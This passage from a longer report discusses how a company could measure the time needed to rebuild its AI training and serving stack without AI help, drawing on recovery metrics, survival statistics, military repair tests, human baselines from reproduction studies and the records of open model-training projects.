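A company could also test rebuilt code during a pause in training that would happen anyway. ByteDance holds back less urgent code changes until the next failure stops the run. After some changes, its engineers go back a few steps and check that the new code reproduces the old loss curve exactly. A company could run a rebuilt training loop for a few hundred steps and make the same comparison, allowing for small rounding differences, then discard the result and return to the original code. That would expose many mistakes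 in communication between chips, but it would miss a fault that appears once a week.

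## Measuring the time a rebuild takes

A company preparing for an outage needs to know whether its staff can rebuild the stack and how long the rebuild would take. Engineers have several measures of recovery time, developed for restoring systems from backups and repairing machines, but not all of them suit a rebuild.

### Recovery targets and repair times

*Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems* (Swanson, Bowen and colleagues, 2010) defines three targets for US government agencies planning for computer failures, including maximum tolerable downtime and the recovery time objective. Maximum tolerable downtime is the total time an organisation is willing to go without a process, such as answering customers. The recovery time objective is the longest one system can stay down before the harm becomes unacceptable. It should normally be shorter than the maximum tolerable downtime,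 because staff have to catch up once the system is back. If a company can manage for 36 hours without its chat product, and clearing the backlog takes six hours, the serving engine has to be running again within 30 hours.

The recovery point objective is the moment before a failure to which an organisation can restore its data from the latest backup. A company that backs up at midnight and whose systems fail at six in the evening loses 18 hours of data, so nightly backups aren't enough if it can tolerate losing only one hour.

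NIST, the US standards agency that published the guide, expects a contingency plan to include recovery procedures. In its sample policy, the organisation tests these procedures every year and trains staff to carry them out.

Mean time to repair, a measure from reliability engineering, is the total time spent on repairs divided by the number of repairs. Reliability Education's *MIL-HDBK-472 Maintainability Prediction* divides a repair into preparing, finding the fault and correcting it, and counts a final check as part of the correction. According to the security news site Dark Reading, the measure began in manufacturing, where devices were fairly simple and wore out predictably. If a factory has replaced the same kind of bearing 200 times, the average is a good guide to how long the next replacement will take.

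Maximum tolerable downtime works for a rebuild too, since it depends on how long the business can go without the system, not on how engineers restore it. A recovery time objective is less useful. Engineers with a backup and a written procedure can rehearse the steps and find out whether they fit into 30 hours. A rebuild team has to rediscover things, such as why an old workaround exists, and nobody can say in advance how long that will take. The company can still set a target of 30 days, but until some teams have tried a rebuild, it has little reason to believe a team can meet that target.

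A recovery point objective makes sense for weights and logs, which the company can back up, but knowledge also has a recovery point. If engineers last updated the specification in March and the company loses the engine in December, the team has to rediscover nine months of changes or do without them.

Mean time to repair is the least suitable measure. A company might run only a handful of rebuild tests a year, perhaps of different components. A few teams will probably take much longer than the rest, and teams that never finish have no repair time to average.

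### Why average repair times mislead

Average repair times can mislead even a company with hundreds of incidents. *Incident Metrics in SRE*, a 2021 Google report by Davidovič, uses simulations to show that these averages are "poorly suited for decision making or trend analysis". SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping large online services running.

*Rethinking Reliability* (Nash, 2022) explains that Davidovič took records of past incidents at three companies, including Google, split each company's incidents into two halves, shortened every incident in one half, and compared the two averages, repeating this many times. *The Scary Truth About Incident Metrics* (Nash, 2022) lists totals of 350, 798 and 2,186 incidents for the three companies. Nash's team repeated the experiment with about 7,000 incidents from nine or ten companies. Although every simulation shortened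 the incidents in one half, that half's average came out longer about a third of the time. CSO, a security news site, reports that the team had cut durations by 10%, and that this did not reliably lower the average at any sample size.

This happens because most incidents are short and a few are extremely long, so one long incident can move the average more than a real improvement does. Nash mentions a company whose figures for one quarter looked terrible because of a 116-hour incident that amounted to updating some logs.

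Random variation can also look like a trend. *MTTR* (2024), a post on the software-failure blog Surfing Complexity, simulates monthly average repair times, with 25 repairs a month all drawn from the same distribution. The average starts below five minutes, rises to about 12 in the third month and is back under five by the eighth. A manager who saw a graph of these averages would probably conclude that something had gone wrong in the third month and that the team had then steadily improved.

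Rebuild tests produce far fewer measurements. Suppose the times follow a log-normal distribution, a skewed curve that fits many kinds of repair, with a median of 22 days and about two-thirds of teams taking between 13 and 36. Suppose also that a year later the staff are out of practice and every team would take 25% longer. If the company runs three tests each year and lets every team finish, the second year's average will still be shorter than the first's about 30% of the time. With eight tests each year, this will happen about 20% of the time.

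Rebuild tests have an advantage over incident records because every team gets the same task. Surfing Complexity's *Fun with incident data and statistical process control* (2025) argues that incidents are a process out of statistical control, meaning that its results vary unpredictably, and that a sample average can't describe such a process. Organisers can remove some of that variation by giving every team the same package, chips and rules. They would lose the advantage if they averaged the time to rebuild a sampler with the time to rebuild a training loop.

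The average also understates what users go through, because a long outage affects more of them than a short one but counts only once. Brooker (2026) gives the expected wait for somebody who arrives at a random moment during an outage as

E[X²] / (2E[X]),

where X is the length of an outage and E means the average. Suppose a company has nine outages of one day and one 30-day rebuild. The average outage lasts 3.9 days, but a user who arrives during one waits another 11.7 days on average.

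### How the military tests repair times

Armed forces test how long a new radar takes to repair before they decide whether to accept it, because they can't wait for years of repair records. The US Department of Defense's *Maintainability Verification/Demonstration/Evaluation* (1973) sets out a procedure for such tests, called a maintainability demonstration. The department has since cancelled the standard, but *Maintainability Demonstration*, part of AcqNotes' guide to US defence procurement, still calls it a good resource.

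The contractor first lists the repairs that the equipment might need and estimates how often each will occur. For a demonstration of 50 repairs, it draws up at least 200 candidates in proportion to those frequencies. In the standard's radar example, one group of repairs accounts for 17.7% of expected failures, so it supplies 35 of the 200 candidates and nine of the 50 repairs demonstrated.

The testers choose the actual repairs just before the demonstration. They insert each fault while the technician is away, make the bad part look like one that failed naturally, and hide any spare part or tool that would reveal the fault. The technicians must have the training and skill the job normally requires.

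Because the testers see only a sample of repairs, they can reject equipment that is as good as promised or accept equipment that is too slow. In one example, the desired average is μ₀ = 30 minutes and the worst tolerable average is μ₁ = 45. The number of repairs needed is

n = (z₀μ₀ + z₁μ₁)² × (e^(σ²) − 1) / (μ₁ − μ₀)².

Here z₀ and z₁ depend on the risks of a wrong rejection and a wrong acceptance that the two sides will tolerate, and σ² is the variance of the logarithms of the repair times. If each risk is 5%, both z values are 1.65. The standard gives average variances from 0.5 to 1.3, which require between 45 and 182 repairs.

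That is feasible for half-hour repairs, but 45 runs of the example test would take 5,400 person-days. A pass also wouldn't give the company an absolute figure for how long a rebuild takes. According to *Maintainability Demonstration*, a chapter of a British defence manual hosted by the Safety and Reliability Society, a statistical demonstration shows only that repair times beat the requirement at a stated level of confidence.

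Organisers of a rebuild test can maintain the same secrecy by choosing the component at the last moment and searching the starting package for files that reveal the old design. The British manual also requires both sides to agree beforehand on the pass mark and the rules for a retest. The fidelity criteria already provide the pass mark.

Other military rules for timing repairs don't suit a rebuild. If a technician finds a manual inadequate and the testers agree, they stop the repair, discard the time, correct the manual and repeat the task. A rebuild team can't start again in the same way, because by then it has learned much of the answer. The military may also leave out time lost to a technician's own error, unless the contractor's design, manuals or training caused it, because it is testing the equipment. A rebuild test has to include time lost to mistakes, since it measures what the team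 can do.

### Rules for the clock

Two organisations can time the same event very differently. Brown, in *What is MTTR?*, notes that the R can stand for repair, recovery, respond or resolve, so one incident might have a respond time of five minutes and a resolve time of four hours. Nash adds that people often decide when an incident began and ended, and they don't always decide in the same way. Organisers of a rebuild test can agree in advance which time to measure and how to determine its start and end.

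The clock for the example test starts when the team can open the starting package and log in to working machines. A company preparing for an outage should start it earlier, when the old system goes down, because diagnosing the fault and gathering a team take time too.

The organisers should record calendar time, person-hours and machine time separately. Calendar time should include every delay, because customers in a real outage would have to wait through them all. Person-hours are the hours team members work, and machine time is the hours the chips run. For example, two teams might both finish on day 22, one after 700 person-hours and the other after 450 because it kept waiting for training runs. The first team might have finished sooner with more engineers, while the second probably needed more chips.

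If eight chips each process 60,000 tokens a second, training the one-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens takes almost 12 hours, or about 93 chip-hours. The engineers can work on the serving engine during the run. The military standard sensibly counts standby time only if it keeps people from doing other productive work.

An adjusted time that leaves out delays the team couldn't avoid is also worth reporting. The military testers record how long technicians spend fetching tools and spare parts, but normally count that time as repair time only if the equipment's design affected it. In the example test, the adjusted clock pauses when other users occupy the chips or a supplied machine breaks. It keeps running during the team's own training runs, because an efficient training loop finishes sooner and a careful team needs fewer attempts.

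In a test of readiness for an outage, time lost to errors in the specification should count, since the company would have the same faulty document in a real outage. If the aim is to measure engineers' skill, the organisers can pause the adjusted clock and send the same correction to every team. Somebody who doesn't manage the team should rule on each pause, preferably within a day, while people still remember what happened.

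The team also logs three milestones. It reaches first output when the engine returns any text and the loop completes some training steps. It reaches correct output when the engine's probabilities and the loop's losses are within tolerance, and full performance when the system also meets the criteria for speed, memory, overload and recovery. A team might reach these milestones on days 5, 14 and 22. In a real outage, the company could then resume service on day 14, though the service would be slow.

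The organisers should record a team's finish time as the moment it submitted the version that passed. Scoring with ten 12-hour training runs, one after another, takes five days. If the organisers waited for the results before stopping the clock, a team that had done all its work by day 27 would miss the limit. The clock keeps running during scoring, so a team gains no time by submitting a version that fails.

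### Runs that stop before the team finishes

Suppose eight teams take the example test. Five finish, in 12, 15, 19, 22 and 26 days, and the organisers stop the other three at day 30. Those three are censored runs, which means the organisers know only that each would have taken more than 30 days.

The five teams that finished took an average of 18.8 days. That figure is misleadingly low because it leaves out the slowest teams, and a stricter time limit would lower it further. If the organisers had stopped everyone on day 20, only three teams would have finished, with an average of 15.3 days. Counting each unfinished team as 30 days gives an average of 23 days, which is only a lower bound. The true average could be 25 days or 60, and it is undefined if any of the teams would never have succeeded.

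A survival curve uses all eight results. It shows the share of teams that have not finished by each day, and it drops whenever a team finishes.

| Day | Teams still working beforehand | Teams that finish | Share unfinished afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8 | 1 | 87.5% |
| 15 | 7 | 1 | 75% |
| 19 | 6 | 1 | 62.5% |
| 22 | 5 | 1 | 50% |
| 26 | 4 | 1 | 37.5% |

The curve is flat from day 26 to day 30 and stops there because nobody knows what would have happened afterward. The median is day 22, the first day by which at least half the teams had finished. The ordinary rule for an even number of results takes the midpoint of the fourth and fifth, which would give day 24. Unlike the average, the median would be the same whether the last three teams needed 31 days or a year.

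A company planning for an outage may care less about a typical case than a bad one, such as the day by which 90% of teams would finish. These results can't be used to estimate that day, because the curve never falls below 37.5%. The organisers would need a longer time limit to do so, even if they added more teams.

The calculation becomes more useful if a team leaves early. On each day when a team finishes, the Kaplan–Meier method multiplies the unfinished share by

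1 − d/n,

where d is the number of teams that finish that day and n is the number still working just before. Suppose one of the three unfinished teams had withdrawn on day 17 because two members fell ill. Five teams would then have been working on day 19 instead of six, and the unfinished share would have fallen to 75% × 4/5 = 60%, then to 45% on day 22 and 30% on day 26. The median would still be 22.

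This method assumes that the team left for reasons unrelated to its progress. If the team withdrew because it was stuck, the curve would be too optimistic, and the organisers should instead count the team as unfinished on day 30.

Eight results leave a lot of uncertainty. Five of the eight teams (62.5%) finished, but the exact 95% interval for the true share runs from 24.5% to 91.5%, so the company can't tell whether most of its possible teams would fail or nearly all would succeed. The median time is just as uncertain. An interval from the second-fastest team's time to the second-slowest's has a 93% chance of containing the true median, and here it runs from 15 days to beyond 30.

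### Running for 72 hours without AI

A company also has to keep operating during a rebuild. A 2026 proposal would require institutions to prove that they can run for 72 hours without AI while keeping errors within agreed limits. It is mainly about chemical plants but also discusses hospitals, power and water. The measures it suggests include the time staff take to establish safe manual control, the error rate without AI, and the share of staff who have taken part in drills. For example, a plant might have to be stable under manual control within 30 minutes.

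The proposal illustrates this with a hypothetical distillation column that has had AI help for about three years. When the operators switch the AI off, alarms become noisier and newer staff are unsure of the normal manual settings. One junior operator has seen the column run without the AI only in training slides. The participants expect to stabilise the column in 15 to 30 minutes, then realise they might need considerably longer. The scenario is a useful plan for a drill, but it is not evidence of how a real plant would perform.

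The idea needs some changes for an AI developer. A chemical plant that switches off its AI still has its ordinary controls and automatic safety systems, whereas a developer that loses its serving engine has lost its product. The 72-hour test better suits an outage that removes only the coding agents. Staff could pass by postponing every change for three days, so the organisers should choose work that can't wait. A training run on 16,384 chips would provide plenty, since at one interruption every three hours, staff would have to handle about 24 by hand.

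Passing the 72-hour test would not show that the staff could rebuild anything. The fastest of the eight teams took 12 days to rebuild, and the median was 22. If a rebuild took 22 days, a company that had passed would still have no evidence that it could manage for the remaining 19.

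## How long people take to reproduce machine learning results

The finishing times in the eight-team example, 12 to 26 days, are invented. The closest real measurements come from people who reproduced published machine learning research or did timed research engineering tasks. These measurements can help a company choose a time limit for rebuilding one component, but they are a poor basis for estimating how long a whole stack would take.

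### One researcher and 255 papers

*A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) describes attempts to reproduce 255 papers without looking at the authors' code. Raff could use standard libraries such as PyTorch and had no fixed deadline. The longest successful attempt took four and a half years, with breaks. All the attempts began between 2012 and 2017, before AI could write useful code, so they would satisfy even a strict ban on AI help.

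Raff counted a paper as reproduced if the new code confirmed at least 75% of its claims. For claims of very large improvements, the right order of magnitude was enough, so a 300-fold speedup would confirm a claimed 700-fold speedup. Raff reproduced 162 of the papers (63.5%) by this standard. The example test is stricter about speed, since it fails an engine with less than 80% of the old throughput.

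Of the 26 features that Raff recorded for each paper, ten were significantly related to successful reproduction. Papers that specified their hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) were reproduced more often. So were papers with more tables, perhaps because a table gives exact numbers to aim for. Papers with more equations per page were reproduced less often. Papers with very detailed pseudocode (an outline of an algorithm in something close to program code) were reproduced more often, but those with terse lists of steps were reproduced less often than papers with no pseudocode. People who write the specification for a rebuild test could learn from these findings and from the reasons Raff remembers for failed attempts, which include ambiguous notation, missing steps and small settings that made a big difference.

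Contact with the original authors predicted success better than any other feature. Raff emailed authors about 50 papers. When they replied, Raff reproduced 22 of 26 papers, and when they didn't, 1 of 24. The difference is very large, but the answers themselves may not explain all of it, because authors who reply may also write clearer papers, and Raff suggests that getting a reply could have been motivating. In the example test, the two colleagues who may answer the team's questions could affect the result a lot, especially if one of them worked on the original engine.

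Raff had access to a computing cluster but never reproduced a paper that needed one. The papers may have left out details of how their authors organised the cluster, or the software for distributed machine learning may have been too immature. Raff's attempts therefore provide no completion times for software that runs across many machines.

The main weakness of the evidence is that one person, Raff, did all the work. An engineer with a different background might have found different papers hard. Raff also chose papers out of personal interest, often to add their methods to a software library, and started with common algorithms that other people had already reproduced.

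### Calendar days and working days

*Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis* (Raff, 2020) gives times for 90 of the 162 successful attempts, measured from the recorded start of each attempt to the date the finished code appeared on GitHub. The median was 53.5 days, but the mean was 218.8 days because some papers took years.

These times are in calendar days. The 90 times add up to about 54 years, but the data took only eight years to collect, so Raff must have had several papers in progress at once. Even if Raff had worked on nothing else, every day for those eight years, the 255 attempts would have averaged less than 12 days of work each. A paper that took eight calendar weeks may therefore have needed only a week or two of work.

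The median also leaves out the failures. If the 90 timed papers are typical of all the successes, only about 32% of all attempts succeeded within 53.5 days. Raff treated the 93 failures as censored runs. Nobody had recorded how long they lasted, so Raff assigned each one 218.8 days, and found that using the median instead led to similar conclusions.

Raff then uses a Cox model, a standard method in medical research, to estimate how each feature affects the rate at which papers get finished:

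λ(t | x) = λ₀(t) × e^(β·x).

Here λ₀(t) is the baseline rate of completion at time t among papers still unfinished, x is a list of the paper's features, and β gives their weights. If an ordinary unfinished paper has a 1% chance of completion on a given day, a feature that doubles the rate raises that chance to about 2%. Readability had the largest well-supported effects.

| Readability | Times Raff had to read the paper | Completion rate relative to the baseline |
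|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 4.46 |
| Good | 2 or 3 | 2.70 |
| OK | 4 or 5 | 0.85 |
| Low | 6 or more | 0.27 |

Raff interprets these numbers as ratios of times, so an excellent paper takes less than a quarter as long. That interpretation is exact only if the daily chance of finishing stays constant. The readability scale is also somewhat circular, because it counts how many times Raff had to read a paper before the implementation seemed complete. A well-written paper could get a low rating because its algorithm is difficult.

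Success rates may be lower in some fields. Raff cites Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach, who could reproduce only 7 of 18 papers on neural recommendation systems with reasonable effort.

### PaperBench's human baseline

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) timed several people on more recent work. The benchmark asks AI agents to replicate 20 papers from a 2024 machine learning conference. For comparison, eight people who had or were studying for a PhD in machine learning attempted four of the papers. Each received the paper, clarifications from its authors and a GPU. They couldn't use the authors' code, but they could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, so the test allowed AI help.

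The benchmark scores each attempt with a tree of requirements. The top requirement is to reproduce the paper's main contributions, and it is divided into smaller and smaller requirements until an expert could check each one in less than 15 minutes. The 20 papers have 8,316 of these smallest requirements in total. Some test whether the code looks correct, some whether it ran, and some whether its results match the paper's. Each one passes or fails, and the score for any branch is the weighted average of the scores below it. If a branch has one requirement of each kind, weighted 1, 1 and 2 in that order, code that looks correct and runs but gives the wrong results scores 50%. An AI judge does the marking, and it agreed with human graders about 83% of the time.

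Three people attempted each paper, working part-time within a four-week window. Starace and colleagues matched participants to the papers they felt most confident about, and after a week only the best of the three continued. On the three papers where somebody worked for 48 hours, the best attempts scored an average of 41.4%, so at least two of them were incomplete. The 48 hours include time when a participant's machine ran experiments unattended.

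OpenAI's o1 model, now long out of date, scored 26.6% on the same three papers. It led in the early hours but mostly stopped improving after the first hour. The people improved slowly at first, perhaps because they were reading, and overtook it only after 24 hours. A six-hour test would have ranked the model above the people. A company that extrapolated from a two-day trial could similarly underestimate its own engineers, since a careful team may have produced little by then.

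Early code can also make an attempt look more successful than it is. PaperBench has a cheaper version that grades the code without running it. o1's scores on the two versions had a correlation of only 0.48, so code that looked right was weak evidence that the attempt would reproduce the paper's results.

### METR's human times

METR times people on tasks to measure an AI model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, some of them from RE-Bench, a 2024 benchmark of seven open-ended problems in machine learning research engineering. Most RE-Bench problems come with a function that gives the current solution's exact score. A rebuild team would have such a function only if the organisers supplied one. As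 in PaperBench, AI agents on RE-Bench led at first but fell behind people over longer periods.

*weirdml time horizons* reports that RE-Bench's human participants could also use AI. Its human times for the WeirdML benchmark assume a typical AI researcher working without AI, but they are estimates rather than measurements. Becker and colleagues did measure people working without AI, but only on short tasks in familiar projects.

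The people METR hires are professionals with an average of about five years' relevant experience, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They know the field but have no background on the particular task. The tasks are self-contained and well specified, like a good rebuild specification but unlike most work at a company.

METR probably underestimates how long its tasks take people. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) explains that METR averages only the successful attempts at each task. Including failed attempts raises models' time horizons by 28% to 47%, because the same tasks then count as longer. That correction is uncertain, since some people may have failed only because they gave up. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* reports that METR plays down its data on human reliability because participants had little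 incentive to finish long tasks. Engineers trying to restore their company's product would presumably persist longer.

METR often has no measured human time for its longest tasks. Cotra, who works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that long tasks are more likely than short ones to have guessed human times. METR added much longer tasks in a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes the human times for these tasks as estimates too. The update also compares how well models and people score philosophical arguments, but it doesn't compare their speed, so a company can learn little from this comparison about how quickly people work over several weeks.

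A separate experiment shows how much AI help can affect the time people take. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that gives an existing model further training. People randomly assigned the newer of two Claude models, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the other, Opus 4.6, achieved in eight. PaperBench's 48 hours therefore reflect the AI tools available at the time as well as the participants' skill, and there is no reliable way to convert them into unassisted hours. It is even unclear whether unassisted people would have needed more time or less, because Becker and colleagues found that AI tools from early 2025 slowed experienced developers down.

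People also differ a great deal in how long they take. ErnestScribbler finds that an error as large as the spread between people would multiply or divide METR's time horizons by 2.3. If rebuild times varied that much and followed a log-normal distribution, the fastest of three people would typically take about half as long as an ordinary participant. PaperBench keeps the best of three attempts, so it probably makes people look faster than a company should expect, unless the company can also run three teams and keep the best result.

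### A range for one component

Rebuilding a component could be easier than reproducing a paper, because the organisers can supply exact settings and training logs, which papers often omit, and an engineer who has worked on the component will remember some of its design. But a serving engine has to handle overload and cancelled requests all day, while research code only has to produce its results once. The rebuild team also has to work without AI and may be out of practice.

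One engineer working full-time would probably need between one week and two months to reproduce a well-specified component of up to about 1,500 lines that runs on one machine. Nano-vLLM is within that limit, but Mini-SGLang is much larger. The lower figure comes from PaperBench, where the best attempts were less than half complete on average after 48 hours, or six ordinary working days. Some of Raff's simpler algorithms may well have taken less time.

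The upper figure involves more guesswork. If the PaperBench participants had kept gaining marks at the same average rate, they would have needed 116 hours for full marks, or almost three working weeks. An ordinary participant might take twice as long as the best of three, or about six weeks. The last requirements are often the hardest, so two months is a sensible allowance. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) is broadly consistent with this, describing AI agents at AI companies that complete reimplementation and similar projects that would take human experts "days or weeks".

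The range applies only to people who finish, and Raff never reproduced more than a third of the papers.

The example test gives four people 30 days, or 120 person-days, to rebuild two components. Even if each component took one person two months, the two would need only about 80 working days, so the team seems to have enough labour. However, Raff and the PaperBench participants worked individually, and a team of four needs more than a quarter of the time one person would, because its members have to agree on how their parts connect and adding engineers doesn't shorten a 12-hour training run. Thirty days is a reasonable first limit, though some teams will probably run out of time.

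### Multiplying up to a whole stack

Multiplying the time for one component by the number of components does not give a good estimate of the total time. For the ten layers in the earlier table, Raff's median would give 535 days and Raff's mean would give 2,188 days, or almost six years. The median of a total can be much higher than the sum of the medians when a few jobs take extremely long. Means can be added, but Raff's mean depends heavily on the few papers that took extremely long to reproduce, and it leaves out failed attempts. If each layer had an independent 63.5% chance of success, a company would have about a 1% chance of succeeding with all ten.

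Ten teams could work in parallel, but the stack would be ready only when the slowest finished. If each team had an even chance of finishing by a certain day, the chance that all ten had finished by then would be about one in a thousand.

Scaling an estimate by lines of code is no more reliable. In Raff's survival analysis, algorithms of more than 1,500 lines were completed no more slowly than those of 500 to 1,500, after adjustment for other features. Production code also includes much that a company could temporarily do without. For example, Mini-SGLang matched SGLang's speed in one test of basic serving with a small fraction of the code.

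Some of these errors would make the estimate too high. Engineers who have just written a cache manager would probably find the attention kernel easier, and a company could install public substitutes for some layers. But the estimate leaves out the work of connecting a new training loop to a new serving engine, because reproducing a paper involves nothing similar. To estimate that work, a company could ask two teams that have rebuilt neighbouring components to connect them, and time this separately.

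## Open replications and company rebuilds as evidence

Times for single components don't add up to a reliable estimate for a whole stack, but several organisations have rebuilt large parts of one. Meta set out to match OpenAI's GPT-3, academic groups have trained large models in public, and Meta spent nine months replacing its own stack before April 2026. These projects weren't rebuild tests, so they had no ban on AI and no fidelity criteria. Their records still cover things that a month on eight chips leaves out, such as big clusters, long runs and expensive mistakes.

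### Meta's attempt to match GPT-3

OPT-175B comes closest to a real rebuild because it was modelled on a specific system, GPT-3. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes training a model of the same size to roughly match GPT-3's performance. OpenAI had not released GPT-3's weights, so the team worked from its paper, which supplied most of the settings, and from public training software. Susan Zhang, the lead author, had already developed one of the largest reinforcement learning systems while at OpenAI. Training began in late 2021, when AI code completion was barely available, so the engineers had almost no AI help.

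*Infrastructure and platforms for training*, a set of course notes, draws on the team's 114-page public logbook. The team had 1,024 GPUs for three months, and idle machines cost $2,500 an hour, according to the logbook. A bug in the code that splits calculations among chips made some early tuning runs worthless. The team also abandoned its first full-scale attempt, run 11, and started a new series with run 12.

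The final run used 992 GPUs for about two months. Hardware failures caused at least 35 manual restarts and, by Zhang and colleagues' estimate, more than 70 automatic ones. That is about one restart per 13,600 GPU-hours, more than three times the rate in Meta's later Llama 3 run. At OPT's rate, the eight chips in the example test would have a 35% chance of an interruption in 30 days, compared with 11% at Llama 3's rate. According to the course notes, the training itself took 33 days, so restarts, repeated steps and diagnosis probably took nearly half of the two months.

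The loss also diverged several times, meaning it rose and did not come back down. The engineers usually recovered by lowering the learning rate and restarting from an earlier checkpoint. They tried a simpler method of updating the parameters, but switched back when the model soon stopped improving. Moving to a newer version of the public training software helped.

OPT-175B came close to GPT-3. Their average scores on 14 tasks were similar when the prompt contained no worked examples, but OPT scored lower when it did. OPT would have failed a strict pass/fail rule, though perhaps not entirely because of the model. On one reading task, Zhang and colleagues couldn't reproduce GPT-3's published score even when they ran OpenAI's own model through their scoring code. Organisers of a rebuild test should therefore rescore the original system with the code they use for the new one, since the published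 score may come from a different method.

### Two months on a thousand GPUs

Most recent open projects have no single system to copy, but some give better figures for time. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 56 days passed between the start of training and the evaluation of its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. The Allen Institute for AI, which led the project, had 1,024 GPUs dedicated to it. At $2 per GPU-hour, the cost of those GPUs for 56 days comes to about $2.75 million.

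Pretraining and the two shorter stages after it took about 47 days, including time lost to crashes. Post-training took the other nine days. In one post-training stage, running a full set of trial settings should have taken about 18 hours but took several days because the cluster was unstable. The reinforcement learning stage lost at least one of its five days to the same instability.

The 56 days do not include the research behind the recipe. More than 60 people contributed to Olmo 3, and they reused most of the settings from the previous model, OLMo 2. They developed the new recipe on models of seven billion parameters or fewer, then quickly applied it to the large one. According to Meta's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B*, research and development can take ten times the resources of the final training run. Two months is therefore a reasonable guide for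 a company that still has its recipe, but could be far too short for one that has to rediscover it.

### Marin's one engineer

Marin, an open project that began at Stanford University, had even fewer people than the example test's team of four. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) describes a summer when the project had one full-time research engineer, advised by a few PhD students. The engineer kept a 32-billion-parameter model training while working mostly on other things. Google provided chips for the project and published the account, so the praise for the chips' reliability deserves some caution.

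The engineer didn't build a stack in that time. Marin had already trained an eight-billion-parameter model with the same recipe and its own training software. Marin's retrospective also credits Luca Soldaini, a core contributor to Olmo 3, with a tip about skipping suspicious updates. People outside the project commented on the loss curves as they appeared, which they couldn't do for a team on an isolated network.

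For about 70,000 steps, the loss spiked occasionally but recovered. The project limited the size of the gradients, then the size of the updates, and then skipped updates that looked abnormally large. These measures reduced the spikes but didn't stop them, and someone accidentally turned off one of the measures for several thousand steps. At step 80,000, the spikes became unavoidable. Rebuilding the stored history of past updates helped for only a few thousand steps, and changing the update method also failed.

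The Marin team eventually stopped the loss spikes by rescaling the queries and keys in attention, a method Wortsman and colleagues had tested on small models two years earlier. The loss rose briefly after the change but recovered within about ten billion tokens, less than 0.2% of the run. The team had known about this method but left it out, partly because a trial with 70 billion parameters, twice the final size, had been stable without it. That trial may have been too short to reveal the problem.

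Another fault was in the order of the training data. To avoid storing a huge shuffled list, the software calculated which block of data to read at each position x:

p(x) = (ax + b) mod N.

Here N is the number of blocks, a and b are fixed numbers, and "mod N" means the remainder after dividing by N. With a = 3, b = 0 and N = 10, the order is 0, 3, 6, 9, 2, 5, 8, 1, 4, 7, which includes every block exactly once. But with a million blocks and the same step of 3, the first hundred thousand reads would all come from the first third of the data. If similar documents are stored together, the model trains on one kind of text for a long time. Near training step 190,000, Marin's training loss suddenly shifted and stayed at its new level, while its loss on separate test text was unaffected.

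The project also found that questions from GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, had leaked into the training data. It had already corrected the script that prepared the data, but the cluster still held an old copy. The leak lowered Marin's score because the leaked questions were formatted differently from the test. Under the standard format, Marin scored about 22 points below the weakest comparison model.

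Marin discarded the final phase of training, about 1.07 trillion tokens or a sixth of the finished run, and repeated it with a better shuffle and cleaner data. Its GSM8K score rose from 55% to 69%, and its score on the coding benchmark HumanEval from 29% to 43%. A rebuild team could easily make the same mistakes in shuffling or cleaning its data. Comparing the old and new loops over their first hundred steps wouldn't reveal them, because the organisers supply both loops with the same batches.

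### Apertus and the layers underneath

Apertus is a 70-billion-parameter model from a consortium of Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre. The paper, *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), lists a core team of 17 and about 70 other contributors. They trained the model on up to 4,096 GPUs over several months, using about six million GPU-hours. At the speed they eventually reached, training on all 15 trillion tokens would take about 59 days, but they estimate that repeating the run would realistically take 90.

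The team had little trouble with the model itself. The loss became NaN once, probably because of a hardware fault, and they went back to an earlier checkpoint. They also tried 8-bit numbers, which made training 26% faster, but the loss jumped after about 300 billion tokens, so they returned to 16 bits.

Most of the difficulties they describe were in the layers below the training loop. A bug in the GPU driver made performance unpredictable, a timing error in the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) crashed machines, and mismatched versions of two communication components slowed training. Storing temporary files on a shared disk caused more crashes. Engineers from the supercomputing centre fixed several of these problems with help from industry partners. The example test leaves drivers and the operating system in place, so it would not test whether people can do this work, which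 a company would face if it had to set up a new cluster.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues also ran an experiment that rebuild organisers could copy. They saved the exact sequence of tokens that OLMo 2's data software produced and trained their own design on it. The one-billion-parameter version reached OLMo 2's loss with 46% fewer tokens, and the difference couldn't come from the data because both designs received identical text. At seven billion parameters, though, settings that were stable for OLMo 2 caused several loss spikes in the new design early in training. A rebuild team that copied every setting from an old log could have the same problem if its model differed slightly from the original.

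Other projects had similar hardware trouble. *LLM360 K2 (2025)* reports hardware problems almost every week while training a 65-billion-parameter model on 480 GPUs, with four spare machines kept ready. *Salamandra Technical Report (2025)* describes training on a new cluster that nobody had yet used in production, where engineers had to resubmit the job by hand after each error.

They also note that few projects release complete logbooks. Even a very open project can fail to keep its records. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training (2026)* says that its experiments vary in which settings, software details and raw logs survive. A company that plans to give a rebuild team its old training logs should first check that it still has them.

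### A hand-written stack and a reconstruction from a paper

Andrej Karpathy's nanochat is a much smaller case. Karpathy has said that he wrote the code almost entirely by hand, using code completion, because coding agents hindered him more than they helped. Working this way would satisfy the assistant ban but break the suggestion ban. Nanochat is good evidence that one expert can write a small stack without an agent. The four hours often quoted for it is the time needed to train the model, not to write the code.

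In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its reasoning model R1 and a paper about it, but not the training data or code. The AI company Hugging Face started the Open-R1 project that month to reconstruct the missing data and code, which tested how much the paper had left out. By May, the project had a seven-billion-parameter model that performed about as well as a small model DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers.

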